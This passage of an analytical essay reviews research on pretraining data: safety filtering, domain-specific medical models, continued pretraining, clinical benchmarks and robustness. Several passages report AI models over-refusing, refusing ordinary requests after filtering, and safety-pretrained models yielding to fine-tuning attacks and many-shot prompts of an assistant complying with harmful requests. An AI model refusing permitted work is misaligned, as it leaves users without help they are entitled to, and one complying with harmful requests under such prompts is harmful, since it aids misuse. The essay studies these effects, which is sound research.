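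Refusing more harmful requests would not be worthwhile if the model also refused harmless ones. On 300 harmless questions about sensitive subjects, the safety-pretrained model appeared no less helpful than the standard one, although Maini and colleagues mention a modest rise in over-refusal in their introduction. They also suggest that the ethics articles teach a model to understand why a request is unsafe. Their main test counts whether the model complied, so it doesn't measure whether the model could have explained its refusal.

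They propose that anyone who releases a corpus should publish a report card with it, showing the distribution of harmfulness scores and how often phrases from 14 categories of harm occur. This would be a useful evidence standard, but their results suggest it should not become a content standard. A corpus made only of documents with a score of 0 would get the best card, yet the model trained on that corpus complied with harmful requests most often.

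Rewriting can also make a text less accurate. In one example from the paper, a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a parent and a child. The opening omits the place and year, and the rewritten version has the victims hanging from trees, which the caption does not mention. A vague history lesson may be acceptable in a chatbot's training data, but the same kind of change to a passage about lethal doses could teach the medication checker a wrong number.

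In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) try to keep such changes small by asking a language model to rewrite each document to meet a stated criterion, such as containing no abuse, while altering as little as possible. They report that the method made highly toxic conversation logs much less toxic, and that models trained on the refined logs learned useful facts from them without reproducing the abuse. In the worst case, refining a corpus takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it, though developers can reuse the refined text.

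In their test on personal data, the method caught 99% of the private details in more than 20,000 sentences, compared with 53% for a commercial detector. To check for false alarms, the team also used the same digits as ordinary values, such as scientific measurements. Precision in this part of the test was 80%, so about one in five of the numbers the method changed was harmless. The test was deliberately difficult, but medical text is full of numbers, and a developer who rewrote it this way would need to check that doses and test results were unchanged.

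### Recognising a missing subject

The work above concerns abuse or harmful requests in general. Removing a whole field of knowledge may have different effects, which Rathi and Radford looked for in models they had trained without medical text. They first used probes to test whether the models could still tell medical tokens from others. The filtered models were only slightly worse at this than unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

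They then trained their largest models, which had already gone through chat training, to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones, and tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking, which still received medical text as input during training, refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model barely learned the distinction, since it refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

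Rathi and Radford suggest that the model trained with token removal was detecting unfamiliar text. Medical terms were almost entirely new to it, so it could do well by refusing whatever looked new. That rule would not work for abuse, because most of the words in an insult also occur in harmless sentences, and recognising abuse depends on how someone uses them. This could explain why filtering made refusal easier in Rathi and Radford's experiment but made abuse harder to identify in Longpre and colleagues' work.

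If the explanation is right, a filtered model should have trouble telling apart different kinds of unfamiliar text. The researchers tested this by training probes to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The token-filtered models were much worse at this than the unfiltered or document-filtered models. The test covered only models with 61 million parameters, so larger ones might do better.

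A model that works this way could refuse a whole subject, but it could not reliably answer a question about vaccination while refusing one about making a virus spread more easily. Unfamiliarity is also a poor guide to danger. The model might refuse to discuss a safe drug only because it was approved after the model was trained.

### Knowledge and propensities

O'Brien and colleagues propose a way to reconcile these results. They distinguish knowledge, meaning precise facts a model learns from a small part of its corpus, from propensities, such as writing abuse or trying to comply with harmful requests. Filtering can prevent a model from learning how to modify a particular virus, because few documents explain it, but not from writing insults, which it can compose from ordinary English. On this view, the argument that a model must understand harm to resist it applies to propensities but not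 to knowledge.

They offer this as speculation, though a further experiment gives it some support. They attacked the models from *Safety Pretraining* in several ways, including fine-tuning on 3,900 examples. On average, the filtered models withstood fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered ones, a much smaller advantage than filtering had given against biological retraining. The filtered models were especially vulnerable to prompts containing several examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, a pattern that a model can follow without knowing any specialist facts.

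The distinction needs some qualification because filtering does reduce the propensity to write abuse. It halved toxic output in Longpre and colleagues' strictest test, so O'Brien and colleagues can only mean that the reduction is incomplete and easy to reverse. Adding material to pretraining data can also shape propensities. In experiments by Maini and colleagues, refusals, ethics articles and labels all lowered compliance, and the effects lasted through a later round of unrelated training.

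The same question arises about how AI systems behave when nobody has asked them to do harm. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers might filter out stories about misaligned AI, in case models learn to act like the characters in them. They cite a 2026 paper, *Alignment Pretraining*, in which Tice and colleagues argue that models can come to behave as their training data describes AI behaving, whether well or badly. Rathi and Radford suspect that their filtering results would extend to such behaviour, but they did not test this. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering out these stories would help less than filtering does with virology, and adding examples of good conduct might work better.

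### Uses that need both

None of these experiments tested a model in a job where recognising danger is the main task. The distinction between knowledge and propensities still gives some idea of what to expect in such jobs, and three examples show where it helps and where it fails.

When a parent calls about a child who has swallowed something, a poison-control assistant has to know precisely what the product contains, how much is dangerous and how quickly it acts. Here the reconciliation counts against filtering, as it does for the medication checker. A filtered assistant might fail as Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model did. When asked how adults get botulism, that model attributed the illness to *Salmonella* and fungal toxins and advised people at risk to avoid undercooked meat and eggs. A caller could easily believe that. Training the model to refuse such questions would prevent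 the false answer but still leave the parent without help.

Retrieval could supply some of the missing facts, since filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant abstract in the prompt. But the assistant first has to work out what to look up. A caller may know only that the child drank a blue liquid from under the sink and is now drowsy. Someone who knows toxicology can narrow down the possibilities with a few questions, but a model without that background might retrieve the wrong page.

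A model that moderates content may need specialist knowledge, even though abuse itself is a propensity. A model can write a crude insult using ordinary words, but recognising a coded one may depend on knowing that a certain number or nickname has become a slur. Most of the pages that would teach such a precise fact are probably toxic themselves. This fits the large loss on the hardest examples in the filtering experiments. It also gives a moderation company a good reason to keep abusive text in the corpus, especially as a model that only outputs a label has little opportunity to be abusive.

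The company does not necessarily need to pretrain its own model. Removing the least toxic text improved identification by only 1.4%, which is within noise, and fine-tuning on recent examples would be much cheaper and could keep up with new slang. A moderator would also have to distinguish a news report about a weapon from instructions for building one. A model that had learned almost nothing about weapons might not be able to do this, because both texts might be equally unlike its training data.

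The laboratory assistant is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose a chemist asks it to tidy up a protocol that puts leftover nitric acid and acetone in the same waste bottle, a mixture that can explode. The chemist means no harm, so nothing in the request would trigger a refusal. A filter aimed at explosives might remove the passages that explain the reaction but leave thousands of harmless ones that mention one chemical or the other. Nothing in the protocol would then be unfamiliar to the model, so nothing would prompt it to warn the chemist.

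The assistant must have learned about the reaction, and it must also be inclined to interrupt a user who has asked only for help with the wording. Post-training can probably teach it to interrupt, but this is of little use if the model cannot recognise when to do so. A developer could measure a filter's effect by giving the same protocols, some containing an unmentioned hazard, to models trained with and without the filter, then counting each model's correct warnings and false alarms.

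## Domain-specific models compared with general ones

Most of the corpus changes discussed so far have been removals. Premise 4, that a different corpus would reduce failures without causing worse ones, could also hold if developers add text from the field, which teaches the model more of what the job requires. People who want hospitals to use a medical model usually have this in mind.

The claim is hard to test because developers call four kinds of system "specialised". They can pretrain a model from scratch on text from the field, or continue pretraining a general model on such text. They can also fine-tune a general model on worked examples, such as medical questions with good answers, or leave its parameters unchanged and give it instructions, tools and medical documents to search. The last two methods don't change the pretraining data, so their results have little bearing on a content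 standard. Yet most specialised systems use them. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of published systems, lists five under continued pretraining and 29 under fine-tuning.

### Models trained from scratch on field data

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, the best-known early domain-specific model. It had 50 billion parameters and was trained on 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text. It did better on financial tasks than the open general models of the time. Within months, however, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 beat it on most of the tasks on which both had been tested. This suggests that a bank would have done better to use GPT-4, but it doesn't prove that domain-specific pretraining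 is a waste of money, as people often claim. OpenAI had almost certainly spent far more on computing, and neither study included a model of BloombergGPT's size and training budget that was trained only on general text, so nobody can tell how much the financial documents contributed.

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* came closer to isolating the effect of the training corpus. The researchers trained new models with the architecture of T5, a family of general models from Google, on hospital notes from MIMIC, a database of patient records that researchers can apply to use. They then fine-tuned the general and clinical versions on the same three tasks: deciding whether a statement follows from a clinical note, finding the answer to a doctor's question in a radiology report, and identifying the sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up.

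| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | Statements (accuracy) | Radiology (F1) | Follow-up (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 220 million | General | 0.818 | 0.662 | 0.594 |
| Clinical-T5-Base-Ckpt | 220 million | General, then clinical | 0.852 | 0.689 | 0.605 |
| Clinical-T5-Base | 220 million | Clinical | 0.855 | 0.710 | 0.652 |
| T5-Large | 770 million | General | 0.849 | 0.700 | 0.629 |
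| Clinical-T5-Large | 770 million | Clinical | 0.872 | 0.745 | 0.663 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | General | 0.869 | 0.729 | 0.640 |

At both sizes, the clinical models beat the general one on every task, and Clinical-T5-Large did slightly better than a general model with about four times as many parameters. This happened even though the researchers had only about two billion tokens of notes and had to repeat them more than 15 times, which usually weakens a model. Training from scratch also beat continued pretraining, but that comparison is less reliable because the model trained from scratch processed about three times as many clinical tokens, and the researchers suspect that they chose a poor learning rate for the continued pretraining.

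All three tasks used notes from MIMIC itself, so the corpus closely resembled the text in the tests. The same was true of the Lang1 models, which the team at NYU Langone tested in 2025 on the hospital's own records. The models had to predict readmission within 30 days, death within 30 days, length of stay, the patient's other conditions, and whether an insurer would refuse a claim. Without fine-tuning, both Lang1 and the general models did poorly on four of the five tasks. The clinical corpus made fine-tuning more effective, and the fine-tuned Lang1 model with one billion parameters beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64 to 6.75 percentage points in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above one who did not.

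These results support training on data from the model's field, and they fit the pattern in existing safety rules, which match the content of the data to the task. Refusing an insurance claim does not directly injure anyone, but hospital records still improved the prediction because the model had to read such records. Neither study suggests that the benefit grows with the harm an error could cause.

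"Domain" corpora also vary widely in how much domain text they contain. The Clinical-T5 models trained from scratch used no general text. GatorTron, another early clinical model, got about 2% of its training tokens from general text. The share was 49% for BloombergGPT and 89% for Lang1. The models with little or no general text did narrow jobs such as labelling sentences. A medication checker that must follow instructions and explain a warning to a pharmacist needs a good command of ordinary language, and few hospitals have enough notes to teach a model that. A rule that hospital models must learn only from medical text would rule out Lang1, the strongest recent example of a purpose-built clinical model.

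A domain-specific model can beat a general one for reasons other than its training data. Rathi and Radford needed a classifier that could recognise medical tokens so that they could filter medicine out of their corpus. A general model with 395 million parameters reached an F1 score of 0.794. They then trained a pair of smaller models, one reading forwards and one backwards, on educational web pages. The pair had 122 million parameters in total and scored 0.830. When the researchers replaced half of the pair's corpus with medical papers from PubMed, the score rose to 0.834, while the score on a separate set of web pages fell from 0.880 to 0.877. The pair trained partly on medical text therefore beat the larger general model by 0.040, but the pair trained only on web pages had already beaten it by 0.036.

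### Training an existing model further

Continued pretraining costs much less than training a model from scratch, and two studies from 2026 measured its effects. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, tried it for German medicine. They had a language model label about 260,000 German web pages as medical or not, trained a small classifier on those labels, and ran it over 428 million pages. The 7.3 million pages it classified as medical contained 5.1 billion words. They trained three general models on two passes through this text, then merged each one with its original version by interpolating between the two sets of parameters, which partly restored its ability to follow instructions.

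Domain-specific training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on four German medical tests from 49.7% to 56.5%, and that of a Qwen model of similar size from 59.1% to 65.3%. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model gained only three points, from 71.9% to 74.9%, which could be due to chance because each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The adapted Qwen model also won about 3.5 times as often as before in head-to-head comparisons with the unadapted 24-billion-parameter model. However, training also made the models wordier and sometimes caused them to mix languages.

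Nobody had checked whether the medical text in the German corpus was true. The classifier selected text only by topic, from a collection that includes forum posts, blogs and news articles. The corpus would therefore meet a content standard that required medical text, but not an evidence standard that required sources for the medical claims. If the collection had contained the false articles from the poisoning experiments, this method would have made them a larger share of the corpus than they were of the collection.

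To find out what a model learns first, the same group (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*) trained eight Qwen models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on the German corpus, and tested each at 18 points during training. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and the quality of longer answers by having another model choose the better of two. Answer quality reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and knowledge after 3.5 billion. Only six models had usable curves for both, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). But a breakdown of the answer scores showed a similar pattern, with clarity, helpfulness and engagement levelling off early while factual accuracy kept improving until the end.

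A hospital that stopped training its model when the answers looked good could therefore get answers that sound more like a doctor's but are little more accurate. For the medication checker, that might be worse than no training, because a pharmacist is less likely to question a wrong answer in fluent clinical language.

Even after the full course of training, only two of the eight models outscored the original models they were built from on a German version of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors. This version is a rough measure because it had only 180 conversations, most of them machine-translated. The researchers found no serious loss of general ability, but they conclude that continued pretraining alone is unlikely to be the most effective method where factual precision matters most. They recommend combining it with retrieval.

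Fine-tuning on medical examples can also fail to help. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared a general Llama model with UltraMedical, the same model fine-tuned for medicine. When choosing the right definition of a term in a patient's notes from five options, the general model got 76.1% right and the medical one 74.1%, a gap small enough to be chance. The general model scored 58.8% at judging whether a layperson would be unlikely to understand a term, and the medical one scored 53.1%, barely better than guessing.

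Keng and Sun then traced each model's answers to its internal components. Mostly the same components carried the relevant knowledge in both models, but fine-tuning had given more weight to a few that favoured calling a term jargon. Turning those down closed the gap. In this case, fine-tuning had mostly changed the emphasis on knowledge the model already had. The study compared only one pair of models, and its second task is not much like anything a hospital would need.

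*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared medical training with retrieval. The researchers gave models the titles of 81 meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of earlier studies, and asked for the conclusions. Other models graded the answers from 0 to 5. With only the titles, Google's medical model MedGemma scored 2.17 and Gemma, the general model it is based on, scored 1.77. When the researchers also supplied abstracts of the pooled studies, the scores rose to 2.72 and 2.58, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The abstracts raised Gemma's score by 0.81, about twice the advantage that medical training had given MedGemma. Qwen3 8B, a general model less than a third of MedGemma's size, also reached 2.72 with the abstracts.

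They also reversed the factual claims in the abstracts to test whether the models would detect the change. None did, and every model scored about 1. MedGemma scored 1.00 and Gemma 0.98, so MedGemma's medical training did not appear to give it any resistance. The models may only have been following instructions, since their task was to synthesise the sources. Either way, the result strengthens the case for controlling who can edit the inserts that a medication checker reads.

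### Better than the base model, worse than the best one

Two large comparisons seem to contradict each other. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that medical models usually beat the general models they came from, while *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found that the best general models beat every medical model tested.

Warner and colleagues ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by win rate, which reflects how often each model outscored the others. The table shows the results for the benchmarks whose answers a program can check.

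| General model | Win rate | Medical version | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.321 | MedGemma 4B | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.461 | MedGemma 27B | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.500 | Baichuan-M2 | 0.552 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | 0.517 | AntAngelMed | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.603 | Baichuan-M3 | 0.598 |

Four of the five medical versions score higher than their general counterparts, though two of those gains are doubtful. Baichuan-M2 was trained to reason through a problem before answering, and the Qwen model it came from was not, so reasoning training may explain some of its gain. For AntAngelMed, the paper's text gives the figures above, but one of its tables lists 0.487 for the general model and 0.489 for the medical one, which would mean almost no gain.

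LiveMedBench consists of 2,756 cases from online medical communities that a verified doctor had answered. Yan and colleagues turned each doctor's advice into a list of criteria, with points for including the right things and penalties for dangerous mistakes. An answer that earned 14 of 20 available points but incurred a 10-point penalty would score 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6%, and MedGemma 27B scored 5.9%. Another OpenAI model graded the answers, which may have favoured OpenAI's models, although its scores correlated moderately well with those of two physicians on a sample of 50 cases.

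Both findings can be true because Warner and colleagues compared each medical model with the model it started from, while Yan and colleagues compared models of every size and origin. Medical training can improve a model of modest ability and still leave it well behind a stronger general one. The Medmarks results contain both patterns. Baichuan-M3, the best medical model, had a win rate of 0.598, compared with 0.663 for Google's general Gemini 3 Pro.

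A hospital choosing a product needs to compare all the models, and on these benchmarks a general one was the better choice. Someone drafting a content standard needs to know whether medical data improves a given model, which is closer to what Warner and colleagues measured. But even the pairs of models they compared mostly test something other than pretraining data. The survey by Ren and colleagues lists MedGemma under fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not under continued pretraining.

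The most informative experiment would be to train one copy of a leading commercial model further on medical text, but only the model's developer could do this, since nobody else has the parameters. Baichuan-M3 comes closest, because it was built on one of the best open general models. Medical training did not improve its results on the checkable benchmarks but raised its win rate on open-ended ones from 0.516 to 0.568. Together with the small gain for the larger German model, this suggests that medical training adds less to exam scores when the model already knows a lot of medicine.

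Yan and colleagues also broke their results down by type of criterion, which matters more for critical work than the overall score. Baichuan-M3 and gpt-oss-120b, a general OpenAI model about half its size, had nearly the same overall score. Baichuan-M3 failed slightly fewer accuracy criteria (44.0% against 45.5%) but more safety criteria (48.4% against 45.0%). These differences are small and the two models differ in many ways, but the results give a reason to check safety separately before assuming that medical training improves it.

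Training on medical text may also do little to fix the most common errors. Yan and colleagues had a model classify the causes of the leading models' 100 worst answers. Between 35% and 48% of failures came from ignoring or failing to combine patient details, and another 22% to 32% from applying a guideline too broadly. Gaps in knowledge and invented facts each accounted for 8% or less. Normand and colleagues found much the same when they reviewed medication errors by hand. On cases from January 2026, retrieval helped the weaker models most. Qwen3-14B rose from 8.7% to 15.5%, Baichuan-M3 from 24.5% to 25.2% and GPT-5.2 from 36.8% to 37.2%.

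### Two evaluations of clinical tools

Many doctors already use specialised tools that search medical sources and write an answer. Two evaluations from June 2026 have conflicting results on whether these tools are better than general models. Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues published *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine*. One of the tools they tested was OpenEvidence, which American doctors ask more than a million questions a day. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that doctors preferred OpenEvidence to three leading general models.

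Feng and colleagues compared OpenEvidence with general models on 620 questions that doctors had recently asked OpenEvidence. They showed 149 doctors pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty, without saying which system wrote each answer. For each system they calculated a win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 24.7 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, the quality of its sources and how easily a doctor could verify the answer.

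OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, supplied the questions, emailed the doctors and paid those who took part. However, none of the authors works for the company, they fixed the statistical analysis in advance, and the statistician did not know which system was which. The mix of respondents is a bigger worry, because 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors contacted completed the survey and about half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. Graders without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence, but by a smaller margin (22.6 points on accuracy, compared with 33.8 among account holders). On questions from HealthBench, which did not come from the company, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 14.1 points.

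According to Feng and colleagues, the *Nature Medicine* study took its questions from an organisation's private version of ChatGPT and had 12 doctors from one institution score each answer separately. Daniel Alber and Eric Oermann, who worked on the poisoning experiment at NYU Langone, co-wrote the study. They had no obvious reason to favour general models, since that hospital system also produced the Lang1 models. But each study used questions that doctors had already chosen to ask one kind of system. If doctors look up drug interactions in OpenEvidence and ask ChatGPT to help think through puzzling cases, each system could be better at the questions it usually gets.

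Neither result is much evidence about pretraining data. OpenEvidence is a finished product, and its lead could come from its sources, search, instructions or answer format. It might even run on a general-purpose base model. Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users. They gave the general models web access but did little to tailor the instructions. Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and in the few where its answer was longer, its accuracy deficit disappeared.

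The study is still encouraging for a hospital, because it suggests that fitting a system to its users can make a noticeable difference without a new corpus. It also gives a reason to have human experts judge the result, because GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when the researchers asked the general models to grade the same set.

### What exam scores leave out

Most of the evidence on medical models comes from exam questions, which state the relevant facts clearly and have one right answer. Ren and colleagues built a benchmark from real hospital data and found a pronounced gap between exam scores and accuracy on clinical decisions, even for advanced models. Exam scores can also reflect memorization. In LiveMedBench, 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their training data ended, either because they had seen some of the older cases or because medical knowledge had changed.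 A corpus of medical web pages is especially likely to include exam questions with their answers, so training on it could raise a model's score without making it better at clinical work.

An exam score also leaves out calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Researchers commonly measure it by sorting answers into groups by confidence and calculating

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|a_b - c_b|$$

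where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $n$ is the total, $a_b$ is the share that are right and $c_b$ is the average confidence. A score of 0 means that the two match in every group. Keng and Sun found that the medically fine-tuned Llama was more overconfident than the general one on both of their tasks. Among the terms on which only the medical model was wrong, it had called an ordinary term jargon in 367 cases out of 368.

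Overconfidence matters when a hospital uses the model's confidence to decide which orders a pharmacist reviews. Suppose the medication checker is 95% confident about each of 1,000 orders, and the pharmacist reviews only orders with confidence below 90%, so none of these are reviewed. About 50 errors get through if the model is well calibrated, but about 150 do if it is right only 85% of the time.

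Medical benchmarks can also miss differences in rare errors. Suppose a general model approves one lethal order in every 1,000 dangerous ones, and a medical model approves one in 2,000. In a test of 500 dangerous orders, the medical model would have about a 78% chance of making no such error, and the general model would have about a 61% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, a hospital would need to test each model on about 47,000 dangerous orders. No medical benchmark described here has nearly that many, so a model that scores a few points higher on an exam could have either a higher or a lower rate of fatal mistakes.

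Exams also leave out patient records, the kind of text for which a field corpus has the clearest advantage. These records are not on the public web, and they differ from the medical writing that is. Doctors write them in a hurry, with undefined abbreviations and slips such as "no evidence of evidence of fracture", an example from *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?*. Edited papers from PubMed are a poor substitute. Changing the pretraining data helped most clearly when the Clinical-T5 and Lang1 models were trained on records like these and tested on tasks that involved reading more of them. Local conventions, such as the two ramipril tablets that add up to an unusual dose, are more likely to appear in patient records than in a textbook.

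Privacy limits who can use such a corpus. Because a model may reveal text it has learned, the University of Florida team behind GatorTron did not release the versions with billions of parameters that it trained on the university's patient notes. The hospital that owns the records may be the only one that can benefit from them, and only if it can afford to train a model. That model would also learn the mistakes in the notes that nobody caught. If the hospital's prescribers have routinely ordered too much of a drug for patients with poor kidney function, the model will learn that dose as normal, and a medication checker built on it may not flag the next such order.

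## Whether broad data makes a model more robust

Text from outside a hospital could teach a model that the hospital's usual dose of a drug is too high. This suggests another objection to premise 4, since a corpus narrow enough to meet a strict content standard could make a model less reliable in unfamiliar cases.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used for. In medicine, according to *A roadmap for medical large language models*, it can come from differences in patients, record-keeping or how an institution organises its work. For a medication checker, a shift might occur when the hospital opens a children's ward or starts stocking a new drug. A robust model keeps working well despite such shifts.

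Average scores can hide a loss of robustness. *Predicting Mortality After Percutaneous Coronary Intervention in a Multiethnic Southeast Asian Population* tested models that predict which patients will die after a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. In one group of patients, most of the models identified 79% to 89% of those who died in hospital. In a later group, they identified only 52% to 72%, although they classified survivors about as well as before. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die, and a model goes from identifying 85% of those deaths to 60%, while its accuracy on survivors rises from 90% to 91%. Its overall accuracy rises from 89.9% to 90.4%, but it misses eight deaths instead of three, which matters more in a critical use.

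### Training on unfiltered web text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) make a bold case for broad data in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two very common English words | 50.4% |
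| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass the three filters above and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb text, minus duplicates and pages that a quality classifier rejects | 2.1% |

Across their experiments, they trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They varied the length of training, often repeating the same text many times, to find the best result each corpus could give. They measured prediction loss on three collections of English text.

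The smallest model did worse on the unfiltered text than on four of the filtered versions, and it showed no sign of catching up. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better without a filter if they trained long enough, and larger models reached that point sooner. DCLM-Baseline had only about 14 million tokens left, which put it at a disadvantage, but it still did worse than the unfiltered text when the researchers gave it 100 million. More than 70% of the unfiltered text had failed the English filter, so much seemingly irrelevant material did no lasting harm to the larger models' predictions of English.

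The researchers then added two kinds of junk to the corpus: made-up words built from random letters, and real web pages with their words in random order. Both kinds made the smallest model worse. Larger models trained with the random letters nearly caught up with those trained on the original corpus, and the shuffled pages helped larger models. At 330 million parameters, all but one of the models trained with shuffled pages eventually beat the model trained on the original corpus. The exception was trained on eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, and it was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words tend to occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". The researchers suggest that a large model has enough capacity to keep junk apart from useful text, while in a small model the two interfere.

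Filtering had helped in earlier experiments. When Longpre and colleagues removed the lowest-quality 9% of C4, their model's scores on biomedical questions rose by 6.1%. The amount of computation may explain the difference, since Mohri and colleagues also expect filters to help when a developer lacks the compute for a large model and long training.

### What prediction loss leaves out

No developer yet has enough computation to apply this result to the whole web. Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text would beat RefinedWeb on a pool of 240 trillion tokens only at about $10^{30}$ operations, which is 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs ($5 \times 10^{26}$). Even a run of $10^{29}$ operations, the size expected by 2030 in one forecast, would be ten times too small. The prediction is also a long extrapolation, because their largest pool had only 10 billion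 tokens. The developer of any model that a hospital can buy today therefore probably still had good reason to filter the training data.

Average loss is also a poor guide to safety because rare subjects hardly affect it. If one token in a million concerns severe drug interactions, and the loss on those tokens rises by a disastrous 3, average loss rises by only 0.000003. The models had no post-training, and the researchers did not test them for abuse, dangerous knowledge or medical errors.

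Besides junk, a corpus can contain false text that looks like good text. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents name the wrong city, and the poisoning experiments suggest this is right. The group also argues that such text is fairly rare. For exam questions in four subjects, they searched Common Crawl for matching documents and had a language model judge them. In medical genetics, an average of 2.80 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.23 contradicted it, a ratio of about 12 to 1. The ratio could be much worse for other subjects, such as vaccines.

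They also work out when a filter helps with false text. In simplified form, suppose that a share $p$ of the text on a question is right, and that a filter keeps a share $a$ of the right text and $b$ of the wrong text. The share that is right after filtering is

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

which is higher than $p$ only if $b$ is smaller than $a$. At the rates that Graf and colleagues measured for planted text ($a$ = 7.2% and $b$ = 5.5%), a filter would raise the share of right text from 90% to about 92% and discard about 93% of the pages. A filter that judges style and ignores truth mostly just makes the corpus smaller.

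### Diverse training data under distribution shift

Longpre and colleagues tested breadth more directly in 2023. They divided The Pile into nine kinds of source and trained a model with each kind removed in turn. They then fine-tuned every model on one set of questions and tested it on 27 other sets. The table shows how four of the nine removals changed the results relative to a model trained on the whole corpus.

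| Source removed | Share of corpus | Biomedical questions | Academic questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.6% | −5.9% | −4.8% |
| PubMed | 15% | −5.8% | −1.5% | −1.2% |
| Academic papers | 13% | −0.9% | +2.2% | +0.2% |
| Books | 7% | 0.0% | −1.6% | −2.7% |

Removing PubMed lowered scores on biomedical questions the most, but removing ordinary web pages lowered them nearly as much. Removing web pages also lowered scores on academic questions, while removing academic papers did not, perhaps because the web and books cover many of the same topics as the papers. The small differences are probably noise, since it is hard to explain otherwise why removing Wikipedia raised one group of scores by 7.2%. The comparison is also uneven, because removing a larger source removed more text. Still, the results are evidence against requiring a hospital model to learn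 only from medical text.

A corpus can also be too narrow in time. The same team pretrained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned and tested them on tasks from different years. Scores fell by about 0.4 points on average for each year between the pretraining data and the test data, and fine-tuning on data from the test year did not make up for the loss. Purpose-built medical corpora can be badly out of date. *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (Wornow, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 clinical language models and found that nearly all of them relied on MIMIC-III, PubMed or both. The MIMIC-III notes come from a single hospital's intensive care unit and stop in 2012, so they contain nothing about COVID-19.

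Research on image models shows that the choice of training data can matter more than the amount. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures, performed unusually well on unfamiliar kinds of images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traced this robustness to which images the model was trained on, and ruled out the size of the training set, the captions and the training method as main causes. This supports choosing training data carefully, but not necessarily choosing the broadest data.

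In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) pretrained models on coded records from up to 1.8 million patients and used them to predict deaths, long stays, readmissions and transfers to intensive care. Five to nine years after the training period, AUROC had fallen by an average of 3% for their main type of model and 7% for a simpler method that counted past diagnoses and treatments. The two methods differ in much more than the breadth of their data. Pretraining on more patients improved the results further, but the larger sets also included more recent years, as the researchers acknowledge.

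Some shifts over time reduce a model's performance only slightly. In *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a study of Hong Kong hospitals, a model trained on patients from 2008 predicted deaths in 2018 with an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.878 for one trained on patients from 2017.

A more recent test shows that diverse data can also backfire. Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2026), in *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models*, used 5.2 million electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, from two American hospital systems, Brazil and Shanghai. The model pretrained on all four collections performed best when the researchers trained and tested a small prediction program on patients from the same collection. When they trained the program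 on patients from one Boston hospital, its average error in estimating age was about 8 years in Boston, 24 in Brazil and 14 in Shanghai, even though pretraining had included ECGs from all three places.

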